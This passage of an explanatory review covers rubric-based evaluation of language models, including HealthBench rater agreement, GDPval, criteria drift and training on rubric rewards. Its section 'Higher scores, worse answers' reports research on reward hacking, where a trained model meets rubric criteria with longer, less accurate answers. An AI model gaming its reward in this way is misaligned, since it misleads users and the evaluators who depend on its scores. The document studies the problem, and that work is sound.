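| Tells the user to treat the stain before washing the shirt | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gives the first instruction within two sentences | 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Recommends a hot tumble dryer | −6 | no | no | no | yes |
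| **Total** | | 10 | 5 | 8 | −4 |
| **Score** | | 100% | 50% | 80% | 0% |

The score is the total divided by the 10 positive points available, with negative scores raised to zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as the standard formula. The developer can see that C lost points only for its slow start. But points earned on other criteria can offset a serious fault. An answer that met all four criteria would score 40%, even though its last piece of advice would set the stain.

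### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, the benchmark has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria. The criteria cover, for example, facts the answer must include and jargon it should avoid (HTN, *openai introduces healthbench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health ai systems*, 2025). OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each one.

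To measure how often physicians agree on single criteria, OpenAI had 186 of them check models' answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 yes-or-no judgements. Most cases had two judgements, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so any two physicians agreed about 78% of the time. But 77% of all judgements were "yes", so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. By our calculation, kappa is only about 0.38, similar to the figures for ranking machine translations.

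OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives the rarer "no" judgements as much weight as the "yes" ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, which is about how well the physicians agreed with one another. The test covered only the 34 shared criteria, so agreement may differ on the thousands written for single conversations.

Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Developers could therefore reduce some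 disagreement by supplying the missing details, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports a smaller check that found much closer agreement. Two physicians reached a kappa of 0.897 on HealthBench items. A third physician settled their disagreements, and GPT-4.1 then matched the final human judgement on 189 of 197 items. The researchers had discarded five items with conflicting rubrics before testing the model. The two results suggest that agreement depends heavily on which items people check.

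The structure of a criterion can also change the score. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined HealthBench Professional, a later test based on clinicians' own chats with AI. Some of its criteria give full points for "at least one of the following", and others require "all of the following". The researchers split each of these into separate items worth equal shares of the points and had the same model regrade the same answers. Splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by up to 15.9 points in the conversations that contained them, and splitting "all" criteria raised scores. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change. A change in score does not show that the original rule was wrong, since a physician may have meant that any one item was enough.

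### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can catch a mistake only if its author anticipated that mistake or wrote a criterion broad enough to cover it. An answer about the wine stain that met the first three criteria and then recommended bleach on a coloured shirt would still score 100%.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often this happens with medical answers. They had one model answer questions from HealthBench and two similar tests. A second model, which did not see the rubric, then inserted a single error into each answer. There were 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers, and in about 80% of reviews they said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

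On all three tests, the original and altered answers most often got the same score. On HealthBench, the original won 59.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win; chance would give 50%. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per conversation, the result was close to chance. Wrong doses and thresholds (such as a blood pressure target) were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians all agreed that these errors mattered.

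Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact altered by the inserted error. In a separate experiment with very specific rubrics, removing the criteria that checked facts raised the share of ties on the hardest errors from 3.6% to 39%. But nobody can list every wrong number a model might write. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against web searches. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this method flagged the inserted error in more than three quarters of cases. It also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers, though some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the answers.

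### GDPval: comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach to testing models on professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks from 44 occupations, such as building a financial spreadsheet or drafting a legal document. Others in the same occupation then compared unlabelled finished work by models and by people, and wrote detailed reasons for their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour. The main measure was how often the model's work won or tied.

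Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time and with an automatic grader 66% of the time, counting half credit when one grader preferred a piece of work and the other called a tie. If the human and the model each won half the comparisons and there were no ties, chance agreement would be 50% and 71% would give a kappa of about 0.42. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, chance agreement would be 56% and kappa about 0.35. Models lost more often than they won, which raises chance agreement and would lower both kappas.

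On this rough measure, physicians checking single criteria agreed about as well as professionals comparing whole pieces of work. The subjects and raters differ too much to compare the formats fairly, but the figures show no sign that splitting a judgement into yes-or-no questions makes experts agree much more. Automatic graders may have improved since then. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an automatic grader agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), though with so few cases the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

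The written reasons did not affect which work won. Patwardhan and colleagues used them afterwards to group losses by cause, leaving the cause blank when a reason was unclear. The most common cause was failure to follow instructions for Claude, Gemini and Grok, and formatting errors for GPT-5. The researchers then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files for layout problems. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

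Fixing a fault that graders cite tests their reasons better than asking whether those reasons sound plausible. GPT-5's work won over more graders once its formatting improved, which suggests that formatting was not just an excuse for rejecting it. But the prompt also included instructions to check for mistakes and avoid wordiness, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.

### Criteria that change during grading

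Both HealthBench and the wine example assume that experts can say what they want before they see the answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners try to do this while checking a model's work on 100 tweets. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things in each tweet and describe them. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the practitioners could edit. They also marked sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the automatic checks that best matched their marks.

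Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most items. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. They describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

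People could also write the same criterion but want different things. Everyone had a rule against hashtags, but for a tweet containing "#Nike", one person wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which looked only for the hashtag character and suited just one of them.

People may change a criterion because they have discovered what they wanted all along, or because they have lowered their standards to fit what the model can do. The change from "all" to "most" could have happened for either reason. The study had only nine participants, who spent at most 40 minutes with the tool, and the researchers did not test whether the later criteria predicted what people would want in practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would stop changing with more time, because people were adapting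 them to the outputs they saw. Teachers likewise revise their marking schemes as they meet new errors in students' work.

Rubric authors should therefore look at a varied sample of answers before fixing the criteria. Two of Shankar's participants graded outputs first and found it useful. Another, who had not done so, said everyone should have to look at 20 examples. In *CriticGen* (2026), people rated criteria written for a particular answer 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.33 for criteria written without it. But if every answer has its own criteria, the scores are hard to compare. When an author changes a shared rubric, someone has to recheck the earlier answers.

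People who cannot yet say what they want can start by choosing between answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people compared pairs of research reports, and a model learned to write rubrics under which the preferred report scored higher. These criteria are inferred from people's choices, as were the features Movva and colleagues recovered, so they too may not be what caused those choices.

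### From rubric to reward

Developers can also train models on rubric scores. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this with medical and scientific questions. For each question, the model being trained wrote a group of 16 answers, and a second model scored them using the rubric. Training then made the model more likely to write answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to write the rest. If the four wine-stain answers formed a group, their average would be 57.5%, so training would favour A and C over B and D.

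The researchers tried two ways of producing the score. In one, the second model judged whether the answer met each criterion, and software added up the weights. In the other, the model read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall. The table shows how models trained with different rewards scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held back from training. All three rubric versions used the single score.

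| What the second model used to judge answers | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench uses rubrics, which favours models trained with rubrics, just as reward models did better when the evaluation used the format they had trained on. Models trained with rubrics also improved on a multiple-choice science test, where they do not have this advantage.

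None of the rewards in the table came from a model trained on people's preferences, so the experiment does not show whether rubrics work better than an ordinary reward model. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) offers a partial comparison. On a test of whether texts met detailed writing requirements, two general reward models from Skywork had correlation scores of 75.4 and 82.5, compared with 94.6 for a model built for this task and 95.7 for people. General reward models can evidently miss specific requirements. But the test measured only what the specialised model was designed to judge, and it did not compare systems trained with each kind of reward.

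Physicians' rubrics did no better in training than rubrics that models wrote with a reference answer, and the gap was small, at 1.1 points. The two kinds of rubric may still differ in content, since *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models did not reproduce the detailed clinical criteria in human-written rubrics. For writing tasks in *Writer-R1* (2026), models revised their texts using criteria as feedback, and another model scored the revisions. Some models scored higher with model-written criteria and others with human-written ones.

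A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *C2* (2026), good rubrics raised one model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by 13.6 points, to 74.7%, while poor ones lowered it to 49.3%. However, GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics into good and poor partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the sorting explains some of the gap.

### Higher scores, worse answers

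A model trained on a rubric may learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes. The checker may mark criteria as met when they are not, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models from different companies review the results.

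With a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose much faster than the reviewers' scores. In medicine, among criteria that the checker had just started to mark as met, the share that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger checker, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak checker often gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for something it assumed but the answer had not stated, or for a related idea.

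The stronger checker did not solve the second problem. The three reviewers preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

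Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the criteria explains this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A model can meet more of the inclusion criteria by writing longer answers. The trained model's answers were longer, and they also contained more false claims. HealthBench's human-written rubrics also put most of their weight, 76%, on inclusion.

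Models made all these judgements, and they may penalize long answers more than patients or doctors would. The link between the criteria and the decline is also only a correlation. Training the same model again with more weight on accuracy and brevity would directly test whether the criteria caused the decline.

One proposed remedy is to give points for a group of criteria only if the answer meets them all, so that meeting easy criteria cannot make up for missing an essential one. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts, and describes another method that leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step. *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the original requirements but automatically revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, much as Shankar's participants revised theirs by hand.

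### Agreeing on the checks but not on the rubric

Yes-or-no questions are easiest to agree on when they are concrete, such as whether an answer mentions cold water. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that a criterion such as "appropriately recommends urgent care" still requires the checker to decide what is appropriate, and that vague criteria can lead people to rely on their overall impression of the answer again. A rubric author can avoid this by writing narrower criteria, but then has to choose which ones to include and how much weight to give each.

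Experts can disagree about those choices even if they agree on every check. Suppose a second expert uses the same wine-stain criteria but gives 3 points for the cold rinse, 2 for treating the stain first and 5 for getting to the point. Answer B now scores 70% and C 50%, which reverses their original order. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for ranking some criteria above others without giving a clear reason. Fixed weights make scores consistent, but that consistency may come from using one expert's priorities for everyone.

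In a small test, Dixit and Hosseini had five language models look for flaws in the HealthBench Professional rubrics, such as missing or overly rigid criteria. The models hardly agreed on where the flaws were (average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the kind of flaw), but they agreed much more when checking answers against the criteria (kappa between 0.74 and 0.88). Having several physicians independently write rubrics for the same conversations would show whether people differ in the same way.

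Some qualities never get into the rubric. An expert writing criteria for a message declining a wedding invitation could easily ask for an apology and a reason, but might not be able to describe the right tone. Explaining a preference already seems to draw people towards qualities that are easy to name, as in the poster study, and training on a rubric goes further because the model gets no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out. The expert could add "sounds warm" to the rubric, but the checker would then be making the same kind of judgement as a rater choosing between two messages.
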